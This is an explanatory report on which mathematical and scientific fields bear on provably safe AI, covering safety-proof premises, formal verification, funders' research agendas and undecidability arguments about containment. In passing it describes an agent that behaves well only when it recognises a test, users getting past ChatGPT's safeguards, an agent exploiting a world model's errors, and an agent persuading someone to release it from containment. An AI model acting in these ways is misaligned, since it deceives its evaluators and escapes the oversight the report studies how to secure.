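# Which mathematical and scientific fields are relevant to provably safe AI design

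## What would it mean to prove an AI agent safe, and which fields have been proposed?

Provably safe AI design aims to build AI systems that are mathematically proven to behave safely, or whose probability of causing harm has a proven upper limit. It is a branch of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, and its proponents are mostly concerned with very capable agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its observations and goals. A superintelligent agent would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks, so people could not predict its actions in detail. Much of the appeal of a proof is that it can cover actions nobody has thought of.

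Researchers disagree about which fields are needed to prove an AI agent safe. They have proposed logic, cryptography, economics, quantum computing and cognitive science, among others, and lists made a decade apart overlap only in part. A field's relevance depends on what a proof of safety requires.

### Why tests are not enough

Developers check their most capable models mainly by testing them, which includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests cannot give the assurance that regulators demand of aircraft or nuclear plants. It points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day.

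Their simplest case is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly three million failure-free miles, and showing a rate below one failure per billion miles would take three billion. The result would also hold only for roads like the ones in the test, and human drivers might get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The method fails altogether for an agent that can recognise a test and behaves well only during it.

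Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge theory depends on measured strengths of iron and steel.

### The parts of a safety proof

In a toy example, the agent is a simple controller that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute, it reads the level and either opens or shuts the inlet valve. The specification is an exact statement of what the agent must or must not do. Here, it is that the level must never exceed 100 litres. The world model is the mathematical description of the environment that the proof takes as given. In this example, an open valve adds at most 5 litres a minute and a shut valve adds nothing.

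Suppose the controller opens the valve only when the level is 95 litres or less. If the level is at most 95, the next minute adds at most 5, so the tank ends at 100 or below. If the level is above 95, the valve stays shut and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts at or below 100 litres never exceeds 100 litres. This argument covers infinitely many possible histories of the tank without testing any of them. The verifier is the procedure that checks that the system meets its specification, given the world model. A person can do this by hand for the tank, but a real system would need a computer program.

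A premise is anything a proof assumes without proving. The tank proof assumes that the sensor is accurate, that the valve responds correctly to commands, and that the pipe never delivers more than 5 litres a minute. If the sensor reads 3 litres low, the controller can register 95 litres when the tank holds 98, open the valve, and let the level reach 103, even though every step of the proof is still correct.

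Dalrymple and colleagues call the combination of the three components guaranteed safe AI, and they include this dependence in their definition by saying that the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". They want the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also accept guarantees weaker than an absolute proof of safety, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

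The proof also assumes that a system which meets the specification does no harm. Few people would dispute this for a water tank. For an agent acting in the world, proving that it "never causes a human to be harmed" would require formal definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite existing proposals for both and concede that neither term is easy to formalise.

### What a proof is worth if its premises may be false

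Valves sometimes stick. Suppose the world model now gives the valve at most a one-in-a-trillion chance each minute of sticking open. Over a thousand minutes the chance that it ever sticks is at most a thousand times that, or one in a billion. Call this figure ε: the probability of harm that the proof still allows when all its premises are true. Let δ be the probability that at least one premise is false. The total probability of harm splits into two cases:

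P(harm) = P(harm | premises true) × P(premises true) + P(harm | a premise false) × P(a premise false)

In the first product, the harm term is at most ε and the other factor is at most 1. In the second, the harm term is at most 1 and the other factor is δ. Hence

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1%, the bound is 1.0000001%. A proof a thousand times stronger would lower it only to 1.0000000001%, while halving δ would nearly halve it. So once a proof of any strength exists, the way to make the agent safer is to work on the premises.

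The bound is pessimistic because it treats every false premise as a disaster. If a false premise led to harm only one time in ten, the second term would shrink to 0.1%, which is still a million times ε. A cautious world model also makes false premises less likely. If the pipe delivers 4 litres a minute and the model says "at most 5", the premise would still hold if the flow were almost a litre a minute higher. But the pessimism looks more reasonable for a very capable agent than for a tank. An agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find an easy route that runs through exactly the situations the model gets wrong.

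δ can also grow with the number of premises. A hundred premises, each with a one in ten thousand chance of being false, can bring δ to 1%. δ can't be derived from the proof itself and has to come from measurement, experience and judgement.

A story from Los Alamos illustrates the difference between the two terms. A colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that the test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reproduces Hamming's account of his answer. He said that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since no experiment could have reached the energies needed. The colleague replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Hamming had in effect verified ε, the arithmetic, but was worried about δ, the formulas.

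A safety guarantee also assumes that the proof itself is correct. The same essay collects cases of published proofs that turned out to be wrong. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. The essay presents this as somewhat reassuring, since flawed proofs seem to go with true theorems far more often than with false ones. The same may not hold for safety proofs. Mathematicians have a trained sense of which statements are likely to be true and choose what to prove accordingly, but a developer who needs a guarantee for a particular product can't choose that way. Checking every step by computer would catch most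 errors in the proof, but it would not reduce the doubts about the sensor and the valve.

### What a field can contribute

The candidate fields can be sorted by what they contribute to the bound. Some, including ethics, economics and much of decision theory, supply definitions. P(harm) has no value to calculate until someone has defined exactly what counts as harm and what an agent is, and a proof about the wrong definition has a large δ however rigorous it is. Other fields supply methods of proof, which make ε small or make it possible to compute ε at all. Formal verification (the machine-assisted proof of facts about programs) is the obvious example. Computability and complexity theory also supply methods, but they are better known for theorems that no procedure of a certain kind can exist. Given such a theorem, designers can stop looking for the procedure or add a premise. A third group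 of fields supplies evidence that the premises are true. Physics can supply it for the sensor and the valve, and cognitive science for the people who supervise the agent.

In the numerical example, δ accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, which is a reason to favour the fields that supply evidence. The early lists gave more weight to the other fields.

### The lists from 2013 and 2015

In 2013 Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, drew up a list of university courses for "Friendliness" researchers. "Friendly AI" was then the usual name for superintelligent AI that would reliably benefit people. The list covered anything that seemed at least somewhat relevant, including discrete mathematics, logic, computability, probability, algorithms, numerical analysis, functional programming, parallel computing, quantum computing,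 machine learning and cognitive science. Helm included discrete mathematics because computation is discrete, while engineering students spend most of their years on calculus. He included logic because nobody had yet worked out the theory of systems that reason about themselves. Quantum computing and cognitive science fit the scheme above less neatly. Quantum computing bears on what physical machines can compute, and cognitive science on what people value and how they misjudge. Other people soon called for adding cryptography, social choice and moral psychology, among other fields.

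Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave a general reason for recommending so much mathematics to newcomers. The open questions were philosophical, he said, and someone had to turn them into mathematics before engineers could use them. This has partly happened with causation, which philosophers debated for centuries. Dalrymple and colleagues can now cite formal accounts by Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern when they discuss what a specification of "causes no harm" would need. Muehlhauser's claim is a strong argument for fields that supply definitions, but it doesn't identify which branch of mathematics will be the right one or help establish whether the premises of a finished proof are true.

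MIRI's next list, in Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, was much shorter. The guide, which dates mostly from 2015, included only what a newcomer needed to follow MIRI's active work. It dropped functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, parallel computing, quantum computing and the books on human reasoning. Machine learning and general AI were also missing at first, but later returned at the end of the basics, with AI included mainly as context. The remaining core was set theory, computability and logic, and probability theory. Readers then moved on to open problems about how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should choose among actions, and how it should reason about a machine when it knows how the machine works but has not had time to work out what it will do.

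These problems belong to agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, whatever they are built from. Soares granted that theory often follows practice, and that people can learn a lot by building systems that work for reasons nobody understands. But he thought it imprudent to build systems that might become superintelligent this way, and wanted the theory first. MIRI's research therefore looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering".

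Soares was listing the prerequisites of one research programme, so the cuts don't show that quantum computing or psychology is irrelevant to safety. The programme was almost entirely about definitions. Its members did not yet have a formal statement of what they wanted to prove, so they could leave gathering evidence for a proof's premises until later.

The guide's later notes loosen it again. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning, which is why statistics appears among the basics. In 2019 the guide steered people with a programming background towards engineering jobs and passed on advice from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, about which mathematics to study for agent foundations. He had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. He also suggested learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems, which give conditions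 under which a function must map some point to itself. A note from June 2022 says that the guide had changed only lightly since 2015 and refers new readers elsewhere.

### The Alignment Project since 2025

The largest recent list comes from a funder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as an international fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, sets out eleven research areas:

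- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward)
- cognitive science
- interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model)
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a trained model and drawing out what it can do)
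- AI control (preventing harm even from a system that attempts it)

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that the order runs roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. CIFAR, a Canadian partner, lists the same eleven areas in its French-language call for proposals, *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), except that the last is empirical research on AI monitoring and red-teaming.

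UK AISI's reasons for including individual fields match the jobs above fairly well. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* page says that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as empirical observation. It notes that the concept of entropy made information theory tractable, and suggests that AI security may contain intuitive ideas that would do the same once formalised. Muehlhauser expressed a similar hope twelve years earlier. The page's next questions concern methods and limits: when a scheme in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones has good outcomes, when it is provably impossible, and how large its error can be. UK AISI also invites work on "heuristic arguments", which a machine could check but which would fall short of watertight proof.

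In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI proposes economics for its theory of incentives, which UK AISI hopes will still hold as agents become more capable. In *Learning Theory*, it proposes learning theory because a model can do well on the measure it was trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting.

Cognitive science is on the list again, with a more definite task than it had in 2013. Current models learn partly from human judgements of their output, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists sources of systematic error in those judgements, from limited attention to moral blind spots. A safety argument that relies on human supervision assumes that the supervisors judge correctly. Adding more judges does little to support that assumption if they all err in the same direction, which UK AISI expects to happen often.

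| Field | 2013 course list | 2015 guide | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical logic | yes | yes, core | no heading |
| Computability and complexity | yes | computability only | complexity |
| Probability | yes | yes, core | yes |
| Machine learning | yes | marginal | yes, several headings |
| Cognitive science | yes | no | yes |
| Quantum computing | yes | no | no heading |
| Cryptography | no | no | yes |

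The fund announced its first grants in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 60 projects were funded from more than 800 applications, submitted from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the projects' fields. OpenAI had joined the funders by then, and BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* also lists game theory, cryptography and computational complexity in the portfolio.

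Few of the projects that UK AISI describes aim at the kind of proof used in the water tank example. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives around deployed systems, including what an AI system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could turn a guess about training into a premise with some support. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with a "verifier" that checks them. The components communicate in natural language and the verifier is itself a trained model, so "verifier" has a looser meaning here than in a safety proof. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports that another of the sixty grants went to two economists for work on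 misalignment and trust between people and AI.

Some of the fund's advisers want proofs. In a statement published by UK AISI, Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, says that provable guarantees suit circumstances where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A proof seems robust in this way, but its premises come under the same pressure.

Mathematical logic, decision theory, physics and formal verification have no headings of their own among the agenda's eleven. But Hilton writes that the agenda deliberately concentrates on areas that the AI safety community underrates, so the fund may have thought the missing fields were already well served. Dalrymple, a supporter of formal verification, worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the fund's backers. UK AISI also warns that some areas have more detail than others mostly because its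 own staff and collaborators work on them.

A newer list is unlikely to replace this one soon. UK AISI had expected to reopen applications in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes the programme as closed and a similar one as unlikely this year.

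## Can formal verification be applied to a very capable AI system?

Formal verification is the candidate field closest to the water tank proof, except that a computer checks the steps. Its practitioners have mostly verified programs of thousands of lines, not millions. Unlike these programs, a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that a training process adjusted, rather than code that someone wrote. Most proposals therefore apply the proofs to the software around the model, or to code that the model writes.

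### Proving a short program correct

This program divides a by b through repeated subtraction. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r.

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

The precondition is what is assumed to be true when the program starts. Here a and b are whole numbers, a is at least 0 and b is greater than 0. The postcondition is what must be true when the program stops: a = q × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than b. For a = 17 and b = 5, the program ends with q = 3 and r = 2, but a test like this covers only one pair of numbers.

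The proof covers all pairs with an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here, the invariant is that a = q × b + r and r is at least 0.

- At the start q is 0 and r is a, so the equation reads a = 0 × b + a.
- A pass happens only if r is at least b, so r − b is still at least 0. The right-hand side becomes (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which equals q × b + r, so its value has not changed.
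- The loop stops only when r is less than b. Together with the invariant, that is the postcondition.

The loop must also stop. Each pass lowers *r* by at least 1, and *r* cannot fall below 0, so there are at most *a* passes. If *b* were 0, the loop would run forever, so the precondition excludes that case.

In Dafny, a language designed for verification, the programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and invariant next to the code. The tool turns the steps above into logical formulas and searches for proofs automatically. In an interactive prover such as Isabelle or Lean, people traditionally write most of the proof, and a small program at the prover's core checks every step. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof, which becomes important once AI systems write proofs.

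A proof can still certify the wrong program. Suppose a program is meant to divide a by b, giving a quotient q and a remainder r. The programmer specifies that a = q × b + r but forgets to require that r be less than b. A program that just sets q to 0 and r to a would pass. For example, it would divide 17 by 5 and return a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 17, which satisfies the specification because 17 = 0 × 5 + 17.

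### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that manages memory, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may access. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that the C code meets its specification for every input. The proof is about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, too long for any one team member to remember in full.

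Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, estimates that designing, documenting, implementing and verifying it took about 25 person-years, and that a second attempt would take fewer than 10. About 12 of the 25 went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest into tools and libraries. Published totals vary, probably in part because people count the tools differently. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives 27. The popular summary is 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, which *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) calls "quite incorrect".

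This was cheap for critical software. An industry rule of thumb for a high level of security certification is $1,000 a line, or about $8.7 million for seL4, and Trustworthy Systems thinks that certification would have given less assurance than the proof. Ordinary software is even cheaper. In 2016, *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* put the difference at a factor of two to three and attributed it to the proof, which needed more than 20 lines, nearly all handwritten, for each line of C.

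HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put the seL4 kernel and other verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attempts to break in.

Later work reduced the number of premises. The original proof assumed that the C compiler was correct, so a compiler bug could have invalidated its guarantee. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary code, which the processor actually runs, matches the C. They also prove that the kernel enforces its access rules. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes that the binary proof exists only for some processor types. The core proof still assumes that the assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct. In the earlier bound, the team lowered δ by proving a former premise, which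 is possible when the premise concerns software.

Size is the obstacle. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, takes verification effort to grow with the square of a system's size. At that rate, a system a hundred times larger than seL4 would take ten thousand times the effort, or about 120,000 person-years starting from the twelve above. Splitting it into a hundred independent modules would cut this to 1,200. Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original one, and the functions of a minimal kernel depend too much on one another to separate well.

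### Guaranteed safe AI and its grades

Dalrymple and colleagues extend this kind of assurance from programs to AI systems acting in the world. Their definition includes a verifier, a world model and a specification, which should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The AI may remain a black box. The verifier can assess the whole system before deployment or check each output before it takes effect. They compare this to chess, where checking a move against the rules is easier than understanding the player, because the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well.

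They grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
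| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof that people can read |

Today's tests and red-teaming mostly fall between 1 and 4 on the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. Grade 9 adds a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. The tank proof reaches 10, but its specification rates only about 3.

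A single system can use a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict what a person will do, but the method is useless if the range is too wide. For example, no car on the road could be proved safe if other drivers might do anything at all.

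They also give a rule for how uncertainty about the world model accumulates. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, that bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. Repeating the same proof would achieve little, since a thousand periods of a thousand steps are still a million steps. The benefit has to come from checking the world model against what has happened. They propose such monitoring, with a simpler backup system that takes over when the model fails.

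Their examples vary widely in difficulty. One is translating a program from C to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. The specification requires that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lack certain security holes, and the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and of what an attacker can do. This is ordinary formal verification with an AI writing the code. Another example is an AI that designs geoengineering schemes, which would require a trustworthy model of the climate and so depends far more on climate science than on the verifier.

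### Code that carries its own proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that computers run only programs proven to meet a specification. People would write the specification with AI help, and an AI would write both the program and the proof. The hardware would check the proof and block the program if the proof failed. A program packaged with such a proof is called proof-carrying code. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis, which applied it to simple properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another).

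The scheme depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. If each step of a proof offered only two choices, a 40-step proof would have 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. If an AI could split the problem into two independent 20-step proofs, there would be about two million candidates in all. A checker doesn't have to search. The one for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because a false proof fails the check however capable the AI is.

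They apply this to a group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. The design software would not produce an unsafe molecule, the graphics chips would not run uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof, and the drones would not take off. Each safeguard needs a usable definition of "unsafe". For molecules, a separate objection is that nobody can model biology well enough.

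Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They think neural networks learn well because small changes to their parameters change the output smoothly, so training can improve them step by step. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. An AI might write that code directly, or researchers might extract it from the network through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, in which case the method would become available only after the systems it is meant to make safe.

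"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" calls mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control. Its argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that whatever is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events violates it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that sequence. This is correct, but it doesn't show that every unproven system is unsafe, because engineers rarely know that no proof exists. They usually know only that nobody has found one, which is also true of many safe systems. For programs without a memory limit, some questions about safety properties are also undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

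Still, recent events support the worry behind it. According to ARIA, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it.

### What can be proved about neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can handle quickly. But a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one. Verification tools instead rule out large groups of patterns at once, or compute rough bounds on each unit's output, which are sometimes too loose to prove a true property.

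In 2017 researchers formally verified properties of networks of 300 units from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. One property was that the network advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft approaches from close by on the left. Tools have since been applied to image classifiers with millions of parameters, but the property they usually verify is local robustness, which means that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture changes the label. Such a proof covers an enormous number of possible pictures, all nearly identical to the original.

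Large language models are far beyond the reach of formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that even a small model of a few billion parameters is "wildly larger" than anything the tools can usefully verify. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but he thinks it would make the conclusions irrelevant, because computers round numbers. For example, in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. Some facts about a language model are easy to prove, such as that the probabilities it assigns to possible next words lie between 0 and 1, but they don't address safety concerns.

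Neural controllers of physical systems have better prospects. Ammann recommends neural certificates for them in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme she directs at ARIA. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until it reaches its minimum, the system must settle there, just as the ball settles at the bottom and cannot climb over the rim. Developers can train a second network to serve as this function. The verifier then has to confirm only that the number always falls, without analysing every path the system might take. This suits a controller that keeps a power grid stable, but it is much less clear what the number would measure for a general-purpose assistant.

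### How well AI writes proofs

AI theorem provers were improving quickly before the current generation of models. Tegmark and Omohundro report that OpenAI's system proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and that Meta's proved 82.6% in 2022. By November 2025, *Nature* had published work on formal proofs at the mathematical olympiad level.

Writing a program and proving it correct is closer to what safety needs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark that tested whether general-purpose language models could write code that passes verification against 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds much of the proof automatically, which probably explains part of the gap.

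These figures are a year old and likely understate what models can do in late 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch AI estimated that the job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit has more code than seL4 but came without a proof. Neither result shows that an AI can verify a whole operating-system kernel, whose parts depend on one another in ways that the parts of a benchmark exercise do not.

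Dalrymple and colleagues describe how provers might keep improving. One model translates mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements, and another tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if it has a proof and is useful in proving other statements, as the original was, and both models train on it. The proposal limits training to mathematics and computer science so that the prover learns little about the outside world. The test of translations is sensible for mathematics, but less so for safety specifications. "The agent does not transmit files" might be easy to prove and useful in other proofs, but it would be a poor translation of "the agent does not leak secrets" if the agent can read the secrets aloud.

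### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple as an attempt to put much of this into practice. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that blocks any output without the required guarantee.

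In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI to use its tools, and moved £18m to the tools. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that general models would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems under software control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

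In her thesis of May 2026, she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has given £22m to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to securing code on millions of Android devices. The ARIA call planned eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. The red team is included because a proof cannot reveal a gap in its own specification. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* treats it as an open question whether the method can secure industry-grade software at useful speed.

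ARIA changed the programme because of the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers are mathematically impossible. But the programme no longer tests whether anyone can provide guarantees about a powerful agent's actions in the world. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple named as his leading candidate for a demonstration, would show that AI has made proofs easier to produce. It would provide little evidence about how to specify safe behaviour for an agent with open-ended tasks.

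### Can anyone write the specification?

No variable in a large network represents harm, which is a deeper problem for verification than the network's size. Even if harm were defined, verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a model of what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they point out that checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black box. Measurable stand-ins for harm also tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them.

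They reply that the specification can describe the system as a whole. Engineers can define a safe distance between a car and whatever is in front of it, even though nobody can define a pedestrian precisely enough to prove that the car's vision network recognises every one. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Hatfield-Dodds is unconvinced because he thinks a world model and a specification only move the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather list concrete threats and ask how each might come about.

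The reply works for the car because distance is measurable. There is no comparable quantity for a general-purpose agent's effects on the world, but there are several for its computing environment, such as which files it may read, which machines it may contact, and how much memory it may use. The access-control proof for the seL4 kernel covers limits of this kind, and it holds no matter what a program running on the kernel tries to compute. So formal verification can already help contain a very capable agent, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. But it can't show that the messages the agent is allowed to send are harmless, and the agent might use them to persuade someone to let it out.

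Even in cybersecurity, good specifications cover only part of the problem. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception of people, or compromised suppliers.

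### Would verified systems be competitive?

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He doubts that explicit code will ever outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, developers will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the risk from them will remain. He also thinks that restricting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because a user can turn a tool that recommends the best action into an agent by putting it in a loop that carries out each recommendation.

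Omohundro and Tegmark argue that verification has been expensive because it relied on human experts, and that an AI that produces code and proof together would remove most of that labour. They also want engineers to design software and hardware from the start to be easy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers would pay much of the cost only once, since they could reuse specifications and proof tools for each new system, whereas they must repeat thorough testing every time.

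The history of seL4 supports both points. The team estimated that a second attempt would take less than half the effort of the first, and it had kept the kernel small and designed it for verification. But even when proofs take less effort, someone still has to write and check the specifications. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise concludes that better AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers.

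The doubt about machine learning itself remains. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that ordinary code could match a trained network once someone has extracted the network's algorithm, but nobody has done this for a large language model. Until someone does, a company that deploys only verified code gives up abilities that its rivals keep. Tegmark and Omohundro would close this gap with a law requiring all sufficiently powerful hardware to block unproven code. Such a law would need the kind of international agreement that ARIA no longer counts on.

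## What do computability, complexity theory and cryptography allow or forbid?

The seL4 team took years to prove one program correct. A regulator would prefer a procedure that could determine whether any given AI system is safe. Computability theory, the study of which questions algorithms can answer, shows that no such procedure exists. This result doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe, although some papers come close to claiming that it does. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a computation needs, is more useful to designers and includes ways for a weak judge to check a much stronger system. Cryptographers have decades of experience proving systems secure against intelligent opponents.

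### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such an algorithm and called it `halts`. Anyone could then write this program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program p, uses `halts` to predict whether p would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so a `halts` that is always right cannot exist.

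Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, state its two conditions. The property must concern the program's behaviour rather than its text, which excludes properties such as code length, and some programs must have it while others lack it. One such property is printing the letter X. To find out whether a program p stops on an input i, one can write a new program that runs p on i with its output hidden and then prints X. This program prints X exactly if p stops on i. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program prints X would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Much the same construction works for the other properties that meet both conditions.

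### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replace printing X with harming people. They assume the designer has a lot to work with, including a precise definition of harm. They construct a program that runs another program p on an input i in isolation and then carries out a harmful routine, so it does harm if and only if p halts on i. Hence no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. They conclude that total containment of a superintelligent agent is impossible in principle.

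The theorem is correct, but it concerns all programs, and a designer needs only one program that comes with a proof. For example, a program that prints 0 and stops is provably harmless. More usefully, a checker can answer "don't know" and reject any program for which it finds no proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues think that even the best case leaves a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but this kind of checker never approves a harmful program as long as its premises are true. It does reject some safe programs, so designers must give up some good designs.

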